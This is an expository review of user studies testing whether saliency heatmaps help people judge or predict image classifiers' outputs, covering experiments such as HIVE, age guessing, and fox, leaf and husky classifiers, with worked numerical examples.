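In an invented example, the map highlights a sensible part of the bird for 90 per cent of right labels and 75 per cent of wrong ones. If half the labels are wrong, a sensible map raises the chance that the label is right only from 50 to 55 per cent. An odd map, such as one centred on the harbour post, lowers it to 29 per cent. The odd map is much better evidence, but fewer than one label in five has one.

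In everyday use, with one label in ten wrong, a label with an odd map would still be right 78 per cent of the time. Out of every 1,000 labels, a volunteer who rejected all those with odd maps would discard 90 right labels and catch only 25 of the 100 wrong ones. Heatmaps can therefore provide some information about errors and still be a poor basis for accepting or rejecting labels.

### HIVE's agreement task

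Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 950 Mechanical Turk workers, 50 per study. Two of the four types of explanation were heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and the other from BagNet. BagNet is a network that scores small regions of the image for each class and predicts the class with the highest total, so its heatmap shows the scores that determined the prediction.

The other two methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, match parts of the photograph to prototypes, which are small patches of training photographs. ProtoPNet adds up weighted similarity scores for the prototypes of each class. ProtoTree uses the matches to choose branches in a decision tree. All four methods explained predictions for CUB bird photographs, and the two heatmap methods also did so for ImageNet.

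In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph with one prediction and its explanation, but not the name of the predicted class, and rated how confident they were in the prediction. The table gives the share of predictions they believed were correct.

| Explanation and images | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
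| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

On average, participants believed 60 per cent of the wrong predictions and 71 per cent of the right ones. With Grad-CAM on birds, the gap was only about 5 percentage points, which corresponds to a sensitivity of roughly 0.15. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that people tend to believe a prediction when they are given an explanation for it.

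### HIVE's distinction task

The agreement task measures how readily people believe a prediction. Kim and colleagues designed the distinction task as their main test of usefulness. Participants saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and chose the correct one. The four options were the classifier's top four classes or, if these didn't include the true class, its top three plus the true class. The options had no class names, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. Comparing four explanations should also make people less inclined to believe an explanation just because they were shown it.

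For the two heatmap methods, participants also said which of the four classes they thought the classifier had chosen.

| Explanation and images | True class found, classifier right | True class found, classifier wrong | Classifier's choice found, classifier right | Classifier's choice found, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet, birds | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
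| ProtoPNet, birds | 54.5% | – | – | – |
| ProtoTree, birds | 33.8% | – | – | – |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 38.4% | 26.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

With Grad-CAM on birds, participants identified the true class 71.2 per cent of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4 per cent of the time when it was wrong, which is about what guessing would give. When it was wrong, they picked the class it had predicted about twice as often as the true one. The most likely reason is that the map for the predicted class tends to look the most convincing, whether or not that class is correct. If so, participants mainly learned from the maps which class the classifier had predicted, which someone using a real bird app already knows from the label.

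If a classifier were right on 80 per cent of photographs, people who performed like the Grad-CAM group on birds would identify the true class 62 per cent of the time. They would do better by always accepting the classifier's label, but participants in the distinction task did not know which label the classifier had chosen.

By definition, BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap shows the most activation, so participants could have found its choice by picking the reddest map. On birds, they managed this only 50.4 per cent of the time, even when the network was right. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps for BagNet's leading classes look similar to the human eye. People who can't see the differences can't use the maps to tell which class the network chose.

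Another problem with the prototype methods was that people and models disagreed about what looks alike. For ProtoTree, the correlation between participants' similarity ratings and the model's scores was only 0.06. ProtoTree's tree also has 511 decision nodes, too many to show in full, so Kim and colleagues displayed most of the model's path and asked participants to make only the last two decisions. Participants probably understood the format, since they answered 86.5 per cent of questions about a simple decision tree correctly.

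People didn't seem to notice how poorly they were doing. On a scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good", they rated their understanding of the explanations at 3.7 before the task and 3.8 after it. The average fell to 3.5 once they saw their scores.

### What the hidden class names remove

Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants would have to use the explanations instead of what they already knew. With the names hidden, only the explanations distinguished the four options, so the study has no condition without explanations.

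This reasoning is sound for the distinction task, because people with no information would score 25 per cent. But Müller notes that only the maps differed between the options. Beating 25 per cent therefore shows that the maps contain some usable information, but not that they would add anything to a class name and a confidence score.

The same reasoning doesn't justify leaving out a comparison group in the agreement task. People who know nothing about a prediction may believe it more than half the time, because they assume that an AI in a research study usually works. They might believe 60 per cent of its predictions with or without a map, so the study can't show that explanations caused people to believe wrong predictions. A group shown control heatmaps could have tested this. If that group had also believed about 60 per cent of wrong predictions, the real maps would not be the cause.

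The finding that participants could hardly tell right predictions from wrong ones is better supported. With equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, someone with no information scores 50 per cent, however readily they trust the classifier. On the same basis, the six pairs of figures in the agreement table correspond to accuracies of only about 51 to 60 per cent.

Without the names, participants also couldn't check whether a highlighted bill fitted the label, as a birdwatcher would. They could only judge whether the highlighted area looked sensible in general. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) asked people about several kinds of explanation for bird identification, and opinions were most mixed on heatmaps. One participant said that the heatmap for a photograph of a marsh wren let them see how the AI had gone wrong. Opinions like this one describe a use that *HIVE* couldn't test, though they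 don't establish that heatmaps improve decisions.

Kim and colleagues ran a version of the ImageNet distinction task in which participants saw the name of the true class, because a photograph may contain several objects, but the four options were still unnamed. Accuracy with Grad-CAM on correctly classified images was 49.2 per cent, compared with 51.2 per cent without the name. Kim and colleagues suggest that knowing the name may have led people to prefer whichever map covered the object best, but with 50 people per group, a 2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

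They also acknowledge that their set-up is far from real use and that an ideal test would involve bird experts.

### How much accuracy people would give up

At the end of each study, participants stated how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over the model with explanations. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2 points for medium-risk uses such as automatic grocery checkout, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as autonomous driving.

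These are large margins. If a model with explanations were used in a car and was right 85 per cent of the time, the average participant would keep it until one without explanations was right about 96 per cent of the time, and so would accept more than three times as many errors. The choice was hypothetical, and people may want explanations for reasons other than catching errors, such as investigating an accident afterwards. But a company that relied on these preferences could sell a less accurate product whose explanations don't help users notice the extra mistakes.

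### When people accept adversarial labels

An earlier experiment compared explanations with ordinary photographs, but the comparison has a flaw. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, altered ImageNet photographs from 20 classes to mislead a ResNet-101, which cut its accuracy from 77.31 to 7.96 per cent. Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged whether each wrong label was "relevant" to the picture. They saw the whole photograph in one version of the task and, in another version run three days apart, only the eight superpixels that LIME ranked most important for the label.

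Workers agreed with 22.01 per cent of the labels when they saw the whole photograph and 30.80 per cent when they saw the LIME fragments. Müller lists this increase as a drawback of heatmaps because people accepted more wrong labels, while Stock and Cisse consider it a benefit. They argue that the fragments sometimes revealed an object that was in the photograph, such as a tripod, so the network's answer was less wrong than it seemed. They concede that in other cases the fragments only made the scene ambiguous enough for labels such as "torch" or "honeycomb" to seem plausible.

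The experiment can't show whether heatmaps make people more likely to accept a label, because workers saw fragments of the photograph instead of the whole photograph with a heatmap on top. LIME had selected the fragments because they supported the label, so workers didn't see most of the evidence against it. People who can still see the whole bird may be harder to persuade. The 2021 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is better evidence because it kept the photograph in view. People still accepted more dog labels with extremal perturbation maps than with confidence scores alone.

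Stock and Cisse also showed workers ordinary photographs that ResNet-101 had misclassified according to ImageNet's official labels. For 39.76 per cent of these, all five workers agreed with the network's label. Counting a label as correct when at least four workers agreed with it reduced the network's error rate from 22.69 to 9.47 per cent, so workers endorsed more than half of its supposed mistakes. Many of these photographs contain several objects. For example, a picture of an airliner also shows a wing, so "wing" is a defensible answer.

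"Relevant" is a more lenient test than "correct", so these figures may overstate the network's accuracy. Still, a study that counts every prediction that differs from the official label as an error will overstate how often participants accept wrong predictions. Researchers can reduce this problem by first having several people check these supposed errors without heatmaps, and dropping those that most of them accept.

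### Agreement in the wrong places

Heatmaps can also change which predictions people accept. Müller reports that in a 2023 experiment by Cau and colleagues, which used degraded images of digits, heatmaps made people agree more often with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less often with its high-confidence ones. The heatmaps didn't improve people's accuracy.

The average acceptance rate can hide this pattern. In an invented example, an app is confident in half of its labels. It is right on 95 per cent of those and 55 per cent of the others. Without heatmaps, people accept 90 per cent of the confident labels and 50 per cent of the unconfident ones, regardless of whether they are right. With heatmaps, they accept 80 and 60 per cent. Overall acceptance is 70 per cent in both cases, but the share of labels people judge correctly falls from 68 to 64 per cent. Verification studies should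 therefore report acceptance separately for confident and unconfident labels.

Heatmaps that look better can also be more persuasive when the label is wrong, so they may not help people judge whether a prediction is correct. Müller's review describes a 2023 experiment by Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada in which some maps increased agreement with an AI whether it was right or wrong. Müller attributes this to well-positioned, interpretable maps in the discussion but to an extended kind of map in the summary table, so it is uncertain which feature of the maps was responsible.

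In a second experiment, on trust, the same researchers trained networks to judge whether a body shape was obese or whether a face looked drowsy (Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023, *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*). They removed the backgrounds from some networks' training images to get Grad-CAM maps that people would find easy to interpret. After 129 people rated the maps, another 209 worked through 50 images each, some of them without heatmaps. About half of this second group accepted or rejected the AI's answers, while the others decided whether to delegate each image to the AI before seeing its answer.

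In the harder of the two tasks, accepting or rejecting answers about drowsiness, people who saw more interpretable maps trusted the AI more, judged it more competent and felt more comfortable with it. Maehigashi and colleagues also report that the mere presence of a map lowered trust, but this result needs careful interpretation because of how they coded the data. They gave maps an interpretability score between 1 and 5, and gave the condition without maps a score of 0. The estimated effect of "presence" is therefore the effect of a hypothetical map that scores 0. For example, if presence lowered trust by 1 point and each point of interpretability raised it by 0.4, a map with a score of 2 would lower trust by 0.2 points and a map with a score of 3 would raise it by 0.2 points.

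In the drowsiness task, people with more trust in the AI's competence accepted its answers less often. Maehigashi and colleagues suggest that these people may have wanted to teach the AI, because participants had been told that it learned from their answers. The result is another reason not to use trust ratings as a measure of over-acceptance. Accepting fewer answers was arguably wise, since people were more accurate than the AI in every condition of the first experiment.

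The effect on trust may also depend on how hard the task is. In a separate visual search experiment, Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada found that highly interpretable heatmaps increased trust for complex tasks, while showing only the AI's result increased trust for simple ones. Müller cites a 2023 study by Leemann and colleagues in which people's judgements of an AI's predictions about pictures of food depended more on how ambiguous the image was than on how good the heatmap was.

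### Guessing ages from faces

If people use heatmaps to check predictions, an obviously bad map should make them trust the prediction less. Chu, Roy and Andreas tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) with 1,058 Mechanical Turk workers, who guessed people's ages from photographs. The task isn't strictly verification, because participants gave a number instead of accepting or rejecting a label, and so could follow the model's prediction completely, partly or not at all.

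The model was a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, with an average error of 5.24 years on its test set. Chu and colleagues showed different groups the same predictions with different heatmaps, so any difference between the groups had to come from the maps. One group saw the model's real Integrated Gradients maps, which mostly highlighted the eyes and lines on the face. Another saw maps from a second model, trained on photographs whose background brightness indicated the person's age. These maps often highlighted the background as well as the face. A further group saw random blobs near the edge of the photograph.

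| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Photograph and prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and real heatmap | 8.0 |
| Prediction and heatmap from the model that used the background | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 |
| Prediction as a range of ages | 8.0 |
| Prediction from "Pat", an AI teammate who "isn't perfect" | 8.0 |

Participants were more accurate when they saw the model's prediction, but adding a heatmap of any kind made no significant further difference. They were as accurate when the AI had a name and a picture as when they saw the real heatmap. Bad heatmaps did not significantly reduce trust, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close participants' guesses were to the prediction. Participants rated the real heatmaps 5.37 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, and the random ones 4.71.

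Their comments help to explain this. Some noticed the problem, and one described the maps as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought the AI had done a poor job of recognising faces but accepted its predictions anyway because the ages sounded mostly right. People seem to have judged the prediction directly, by comparing it with the face, and treated the map as optional.

As expected, error was lowest with the real maps and highest with the random ones, but the gap was 0.7 years, and Chu and colleagues had designed the study to detect differences of a full year. Given the confidence interval for trust, random maps could also have moved guesses up to about 1.5 years further from the prediction. The experiment therefore rules out a strong reaction to bad maps, but people may still have reacted a little.

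It also suggests that people can over-accept predictions without seeing a heatmap. Chu and colleagues looked separately at cases where the person's guess was better than average and the model's was worse than average. In these cases, people who saw only the prediction had errors 1.1 years larger than people without any help, and so did people who also saw a real heatmap. The heatmaps neither stopped bad predictions from misleading people nor made the problem noticeably worse.

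Chu and colleagues went through 200 heatmaps by hand and summarised which parts of the face mattered most to the model, listing the areas around the eyes and lines on the face first. People who received this summary without a prediction made errors 1.2 years smaller than people without help. Individual heatmaps shown without predictions had no significant effect. The summary may have been easier to apply because it described in words what to look for.

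### Maps that did help people judge correctness

Müller's review includes some better results from visual question answering, in which an AI answers questions about a picture, such as the colour of a bird's bill. In a 2018 study by Park and colleagues, heatmaps helped people to predict whether the AI would be correct. In a 2020 study by Alipour and colleagues, they helped only when the AI was wrong, which is when a person checking its answers most needs help. Irrelevant highlights may be easier to recognise in this task because the question directs attention to a particular part of the picture. If the question is about the bill and the heatmap highlights the feet, even a person who knows nothing about birds has reason to doubt the answer.

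The evidence is mixed even there. Heatmaps didn't improve people's predictions of the AI's accuracy in a 2018 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues or in a 2021 study by Ray and colleagues. But Ray and colleagues also tested an error map, which marks the areas that the AI may have processed incorrectly. People predicted the AI's accuracy better when they saw this map together with the ordinary heatmap. For the ring-billed gull, an ordinary heatmap would highlight the bill whether or not the app had interpreted it correctly, while an error map could show the volunteer that the app may have misread the bill.

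## Predicting what the classifier will say

In a verification task, participants can judge whether the classifier's label is correct without knowing how the classifier works. In forward prediction, they don't see the label and have to predict it, even when it is wrong.

The task draws on how people understand simple models. Colin and colleagues argue that people find a linear classifier interpretable because they can grasp how it works and predict its output for any input. Nobody can work through an image network's calculations by hand, but a volunteer who has studied the bird app might arrive at a rule, such as that it labels a bird a herring gull whenever the bird is standing on a post. If the rule holds for new photographs, the volunteer has learned something true about the app. The best photographs for testing such a rule are those the app gets wrong.

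### When the map gives the answer away

Some researchers show the heatmap next to the test image. Others show heatmaps only in a training phase and then test people on photographs without them.

Suppose a worthless attribution method coloured the left half of the picture whenever the app's answer was "herring gull" and the right half whenever it was "ring-billed gull". If participants saw the map during the test, they would soon predict the app's answers perfectly without knowing what the app responds to in a gull. Colin and colleagues keep maps out of the test for this reason.

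Real heatmaps also give away the predicted label, but less completely. If a photograph contains a dog and a ball and the map covers the ball, the label is probably "tennis ball". A participant who guesses this has read the map correctly but may have learned nothing that helps with the next photograph. People also rarely need to guess a prediction from its heatmap outside experiments, since software that can draw the heatmap can show the prediction too.

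*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) tested heatmaps by asking 200 participants from 21 countries which of two objects the model was focusing on. Each participant saw heatmaps for 31 images that contained at least two objects. The researchers had generated each map from a hidden text prompt, using either a standard attribution method or the paper's modified version. As in the first human experiment in the Grad-CAM paper, a correct answer therefore matched the object the researchers had chosen, not a prediction by the model.

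Keeping maps out of the test removes the leak but makes the task harder, because people have to turn a few examples with heatmaps into a rule, remember it and notice where it applies. They may fail at this even if the maps were readable.

### What the designs borrow from psychophysics

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how changes in a stimulus affect what people perceive. Colin and colleagues describe their experiments as psychophysics, and most forward prediction studies use some of its practices.

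In a forced-choice task, participants must pick one of the labels on offer and can't answer "don't know". This makes the scores of cautious and confident people comparable, and guessing has a known success rate (50 per cent with two labels). Participants also answer many quick questions, because a single two-way choice gives very little information about a participant. Colin and colleagues had 30 people answer 21 questions each, which gave about 630 answers for every kind of map. The researchers also show everyone the same sort of photographs, so that only the map differs.

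Putting a few observers through every condition, as laboratory psychophysics often does, doesn't work when participants are learning about a classifier. Someone who has discovered from Grad-CAM that the network relies on snow can't forget it before starting the condition without maps. Colin and colleagues criticise an earlier study in which everyone saw the items first without explanations and then with them, because practice alone could have produced an improvement. In their own study, they gave each person only one condition. With this design, differences between people add noise to the comparison, so such studies need more participants.

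### Maps on the examples but not on the question

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict the output of a VGG16 network that detects 20 kinds of object. They deliberately used a network that performed worse than the best available, with an average precision of 0.74 on new images, so that it would have weaknesses for participants to discover.

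Participants predicted whether the network would detect a cat in seven test photographs and a horse in seven others. Above each photograph were 12 similar training images with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false detections. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap beside each training image, made by layer-wise relevance propagation, but nobody saw one for the test photograph. The study used a two-by-two design in which half of the participants saw bar charts of the network's ten highest class scores, so one group had both aids and another had neither.

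People with heatmaps predicted 60.7 per cent of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for people without them (p = 0.045). Showing the scores made no significant difference, and the heatmaps were no more useful with the scores than without them. On 14 questions, a gain of 5.6 percentage points is less than one extra correct answer per person.

Participants' accuracy of 60.7 per cent was lower than the 71.4 per cent they would have scored by answering "yes" every time. The test set contained six correct detections, four misses and four false detections, but no photographs in which the network had correctly found nothing, so the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs. Participants didn't know this mix and can't be blamed for not always answering "yes", but 50 per cent isn't a sensible benchmark for their result.

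Across all conditions, people correctly predicted 79.4 per cent of the correct detections, 46.9 per cent of the false ones and 36.7 per cent of the misses. They expected the network to be correct 67.3 per cent of the time, but it was correct on only 42.9 per cent of the images. Alqaraawi and colleagues give somewhat higher figures for the errors in their conclusion (49.2 per cent for false detections and 43.8 per cent for misses), in a passage about people who had maps. If those figures belong to the map group, the counts add up exactly, and people without maps would have predicted only about 30 per cent of the misses. Of the map group's 25 extra correct answers, 18 would then concern animals that the network had failed to detect. This would be a real improvement on the outcome that people predicted least well. However, it comes from only four photographs, and Alqaraawi and colleagues caution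 that their design doesn't support conclusions about separate types of outcome.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. Things a heatmap could point at, such as legs, ears or the animal's outline, made up 83.9 per cent of the features named with maps and 54.6 per cent of those named without. People without maps mentioned background and colour more often. People who notice legs still don't know how much the score would fall if the legs were hidden, or how the network responds to legs seen from another angle. If the network had missed a horse because the photograph was dark, a heatmap that drew attention to legs could have distracted people from the reason.

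### Guessing the wrong label

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) tested whether heatmaps help people work out which wrong label a classifier had given an image. Each of 150 Mechanical Turk workers saw an ImageNet photograph with its correct label and was told that an algorithm had got it wrong. The worker then tried to pick the algorithm's answer from five options, four of which were random ImageNet labels. The classifier was right on 78.67 per cent of ImageNet images, but the study used only images it got wrong.

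Workers in the heatmap condition saw five maps at once beside the photograph in question. Three were extremal perturbation masks that kept 20, 40 or 50 per cent of the image, and the others came from Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. In the first experiment, workers chose the right option 73 per cent of the time with maps and 81 per cent without. This comparison was loose because the two conditions used different photographs and most workers took part in both. In the second experiment, both conditions used the same 200 photographs and each worker took part in only one condition. The maps lowered accuracy slightly more there, from 73 per cent to 63 per cent.

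Shen and Huang had sorted the errors by their likely cause, and the breakdown for the second experiment explains much of the result.

| Likely cause of the error | Images | Correct without maps | Correct with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| It named another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The wrong class looks similar | 112 | 84% | 66% |
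| It relied on the surroundings | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The official label was doubtful | 6 | 77% | 67% |

The 112 photographs of lookalikes account for nearly all of the ten-point drop. They were also the easiest without maps, probably because the other options were random. If the photograph shows a husky and the options are "malamute" and four labels such as "toaster", people can choose correctly without knowing how the network works, and an extra picture can only distract them. If the alternatives had been four other breeds of dog, the workers without maps would have lost this advantage, and the result might have been different.

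The same thing may have happened with errors that came from the surroundings. The classifier had labelled one photograph of a bathroom "shower curtain", although there was no curtain in it. Someone who sees a bathroom and one bathroom word among five options will probably choose that word, but a map that highlights some tiles gives them a reason to doubt that choice.

When the classifier had used part of the object or named a different object, people did slightly better with maps in both experiments, but the differences were not statistically significant. In those cases, the position of the highlight does carry information about the label. Shen and Huang also acknowledge that the five maps on one page may have interfered with one another. The experiments therefore show that a crowded display of maps can make people's predictions worse when common sense already works well. They are weaker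 evidence about how a single map affects harder predictions.

### Fifteen training images and three classifiers

Colin and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They gathered data from 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers but analyzed only the 723 who passed the screening described earlier. The results therefore describe people who understood heatmaps quickly.

Each person completed three sessions. In each session, they first saw five training images with the classifier's predictions, and were then tested on seven new images without predictions or heatmaps. Six groups saw a heatmap with every training image, and each group's heatmaps came from a different attribution method. A seventh group saw no heatmaps, and the eighth saw control heatmaps that highlighted eye-catching regions. Nobody saw the true labels during training, because the aim was to learn what the classifier predicts, not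 what is in the picture.

The study included all eight groups for each of three classifiers. The husky–wolf classifier was an InceptionV1 network that relied on the background, like the classifier in the study by Ribeiro and colleagues that inspired it. The other two were the leaf and fox classifiers mentioned earlier.

To compare methods, Colin and colleagues defined a score called Utility-K, where $K$ is the number of training images seen so far:

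$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy after } K \text{ training images with maps}}{\text{accuracy after } K \text{ training images without maps}}$$

A value above 1 means that the maps helped. For Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, the calculation runs as follows.

| Training images seen | With Grad-CAM | Without maps | Utility-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.6% | 55.7% | 1.39 |
| 10 | 85.7% | 66.2% | 1.29 |
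| 15 | 84.1% | 62.9% | 1.34 |

Colin and colleagues summarise the three values as the area under the curve, which here equals their average, 1.34. They call this the method's Utility.

| Map shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
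| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Utility is a ratio, so its maximum depends on how well people do without maps. In the last session, the leaf group without maps predicted 78.6 per cent of the classifier's answers correctly, so even perfect predictions with maps would have scored only 1.27. The maximum in the first husky session was 1.80. Averaged over the sessions, Grad-CAM removed about 54 per cent of people's mistakes on huskies and wolves, and gradient saliency removed about 39 per cent on leaves. By this measure, the two benefits are closer in size than they appear from the Utility scores of 1.34 and 1.13.

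These are the best results for heatmaps in any forward prediction study described here, and the husky result is large. From a few coloured examples, people learned that the background decided the label, and they could apply that to new photographs. The rule is unusually easy to state, though, and someone who has understood "snow means wolf" can predict the network's output without looking at the animal.

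The leaf results are more impressive in that respect, since the participants knew nothing about botany and the useful details were things like veins and leaf edges. Participants who saw maps from Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients did significantly better than those who saw no maps. The advantage was biggest at the beginning. After five training images, those three groups averaged about 83 per cent and the group without maps 70 per cent. After fifteen, they averaged about 85 and 79 per cent. People without maps were still improving, so the maps may have helped participants learn sooner without raising the level they would eventually reach, which a longer experiment could settle.

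The maps gave no significant benefit with the foxes, and Grad-CAM, which had clearly done best on huskies and wolves, scored lowest. Colin and colleagues attribute the failure to how similar the highlighted regions of the two species look, and they found that automatic faithfulness scores didn't predict which methods would help. According to Müller, a 2023 study by Fel and colleagues also found that maps helped people predict the leaf classifier but not the fox classifier. Fel was a lead author of both studies, so the later one isn't an independent replication.

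The control heatmaps are thin evidence for Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The control group did worse than the group without maps on the huskies and foxes but slightly better on the leaves. The average gap on the huskies was 3 points, which chance could easily produce with about 30 people in each group. The controls do show that coloured patches alone didn't produce the benefits in the first two experiments.

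Real heatmaps are more likely to be partly wrong than entirely wrong, as control heatmaps are. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tests different degrees of error. Participants learned to predict whether an AI would assign a time-series plot to class A or class B, with a heatmap laid over the plot. Depending on the group, the heatmap had a 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent overlap with the region that really separated the classes. Participants saw the AI's answer after each prediction during training, but not during the test. A line graph has far fewer places to look than a photograph. But the same four levels would be easy to produce for pictures with a planted cue, and they would show how inaccurate a heatmap can become before people stop learning from it.

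### People expect the classifier to see what they see

Participants in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study expected the network to be right much more often than it was. Two studies from Rutgers University offer an explanation. When people have to predict what an unfamiliar agent will do, they assume that it will think as they do, which the researchers call belief projection. Most adults can tell a barn from a flagpole, so they expect a classifier to be able to as well.

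*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea with 631 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker guessed how a "robot" (a version of ResNet-50) would classify 150 photographs, choosing between two labels each time. The robot was right on 50 of the photographs and wrong on 100. When it was wrong, the two options were the true label and the robot's label. Workers received no feedback. They were split among 15 conditions, which differed in whether workers saw heatmaps, example images and real class names.

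The researchers chose the explanations by "Bayesian teaching", in which a teacher picks the evidence most likely to lead a learner to a particular conclusion, given how the learner reasons. A second neural network served as the learner, and the researchers searched for example images that would lead it to the robot's answer. They made the heatmap on the same principle. They covered the photograph with 1,000 random masks and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left the robot's label probable. In the conditions with maps, the heatmap stayed on the screen while workers chose.

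A person who always knew the true label and always predicted that the robot would give it would predict all of the robot's correct answers and none of its errors. Workers without explanations came fairly close to that, predicting 85.3 per cent of the correct answers and 32.5 per cent of the errors. Workers who saw both heatmaps and well-chosen examples predicted 78.9 per cent of the correct answers and 44.0 per cent of the errors. Overall accuracy rose from 49.8 to 55.0 per cent.

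That gain depends on the robot being wrong two times out of three. If it had been wrong on a quarter of the photographs and people had behaved the same way, the explanations would have lowered their accuracy from about 72 to 70 per cent. The explanations would raise accuracy only for a classifier that errs on more than about 36 per cent of images.

The signal detection measures introduced for the bird study make the change clearer. If predicting that the robot will be right counts as acceptance, sensitivity rose from about 0.60 to 0.65, while the criterion moved from −0.75 to −0.48. People with explanations expected more mistakes but were hardly better at telling which photographs the robot would get wrong. The separate effect of heatmaps across all the conditions looks the same or slightly worse. Adding maps multiplied the odds of choosing the true label by about 0.57 when the robot was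 right and by 0.65 when it was wrong. If the maps had helped people see where the robot was wrong, the second number should have been well below the first.

The later study is better evidence for heatmaps, because it tested them without example images. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. They used 89 photographs, 30 of which a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. 41 people predicted the model's labels from the photographs alone, and another 46 also saw a heatmap for each photograph.

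Without maps, people chose the true label 73 per cent of the time, although the network had chosen it for only a third of the photographs. Maps raised the accuracy of people's predictions by about 14 points on the network's errors and lowered it by about 3 points on its correct answers, so this time people did distinguish between errors and correct answers. If the network had misclassified only one photograph in four, the same changes would still have raised overall accuracy by about one point. The effect varied a good deal between photographs, and predictions got worse with the map for 33 of the 89.

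The researchers wanted to explain that variation too. Their theory says that people look at a heatmap and ask whether they would have highlighted the same region themselves to justify a label. For an image $x$, a map $e$ and a label $c$, the belief that the classifier chose $c$ follows Bayes' rule:

$$P(c\mid e,x)=\frac{p(e\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x)}{\sum_{c'}p(e\mid c',x)\,P(c'\mid x)},\qquad p(e\mid c,x)=\lambda\exp\bigl[-\lambda\,(1-s_c)\bigr]$$

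$P(c\mid x)$ is what people expect before they see the map, and the researchers took it from the group without maps. The similarity $s_c$ compares the map with the region people would mark for label $c$. To find these regions, the researchers asked other participants to draw around the important regions for each label. The number $\lambda$ sets how quickly belief falls as the map departs from that region, and is the only value the researchers fitted to the answers.

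In an invented example, a photograph shows a gull on a boat, and people predict whether the classifier will answer "gull" or "boat". Before seeing a map, they give "gull" an 80 per cent chance. The map covers most of the boat, so its similarity to the region people would mark is 0.7 for "boat" and 0.3 for "gull". With $\lambda$ at 4, the map is about five times as likely under "boat" as under "gull", and the belief in "boat" rises from 20 to 55 per cent. If the options had been "herring gull" and "ring-billed gull", people would have marked much the same part of the bird for both. The two similarities would then be nearly equal, and the map would barely change people's beliefs.

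The theory's predictions for the 89 photographs correlated strongly with people's answers (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match in order). Some of that correlation comes from the theory's first ingredient, the expectations of people without maps, which alone would predict many of the answers. Adding the similarity term, a stricter test of the theory, improved the predictions by a modest but statistically reliable amount.

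The theory also describes the kind of reading that Colin and colleagues tried to exclude, in which people compare the highlighted area with the two possible labels and work out which one fits. This can correct a wrong expectation about one photograph without people learning any general rule about the classifier.

### Is prediction what users need?

A doctor or a birdwatcher already has the classifier's answer and has no reason to guess it, which is Buçinca and colleagues' main objection to proxy tasks. Yang, Folke and Shafto concede that their task is a few steps away from real uses such as auditing or debugging a system.

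For some purposes, there are good reasons to test whether people can predict the classifier's output. Müller's point that developers and safety evaluators need to anticipate a classifier also applies to anyone who decides which images to send it. A volunteer organiser who can foresee which photographs the bird app will get wrong can send those to a person instead. Colin and colleagues add that, according to a large literature in psychology, explanations exist to help people learn things that carry over to new cases. Asking people to predict the classifier's output on new images tests that learning directly, rather than whether they like an explanation or agree with it.

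None of this shows that a map that passes the test will help someone who sees the label, and the results so far suggest that it won't. In Müller's review, heatmaps used in tasks about the AI mostly helped when the AI was wrong, but those used in tasks about the image helped only when the AI was right. The experiments on the two tasks show the same pattern. The maps in the Rutgers studies made people more ready to expect an error, whereas Grad-CAM, in the verification experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, made people more ready to accept correct labels and didn't help them reject wrong ones.

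The difference makes sense if people use a map to test an idea they already have. Without a label, they start from what they see in the photograph and take an odd highlight as a sign that the classifier chose a different label. If they are shown a label, they look for support for it and find that support in a highlight on the right part of the bird.

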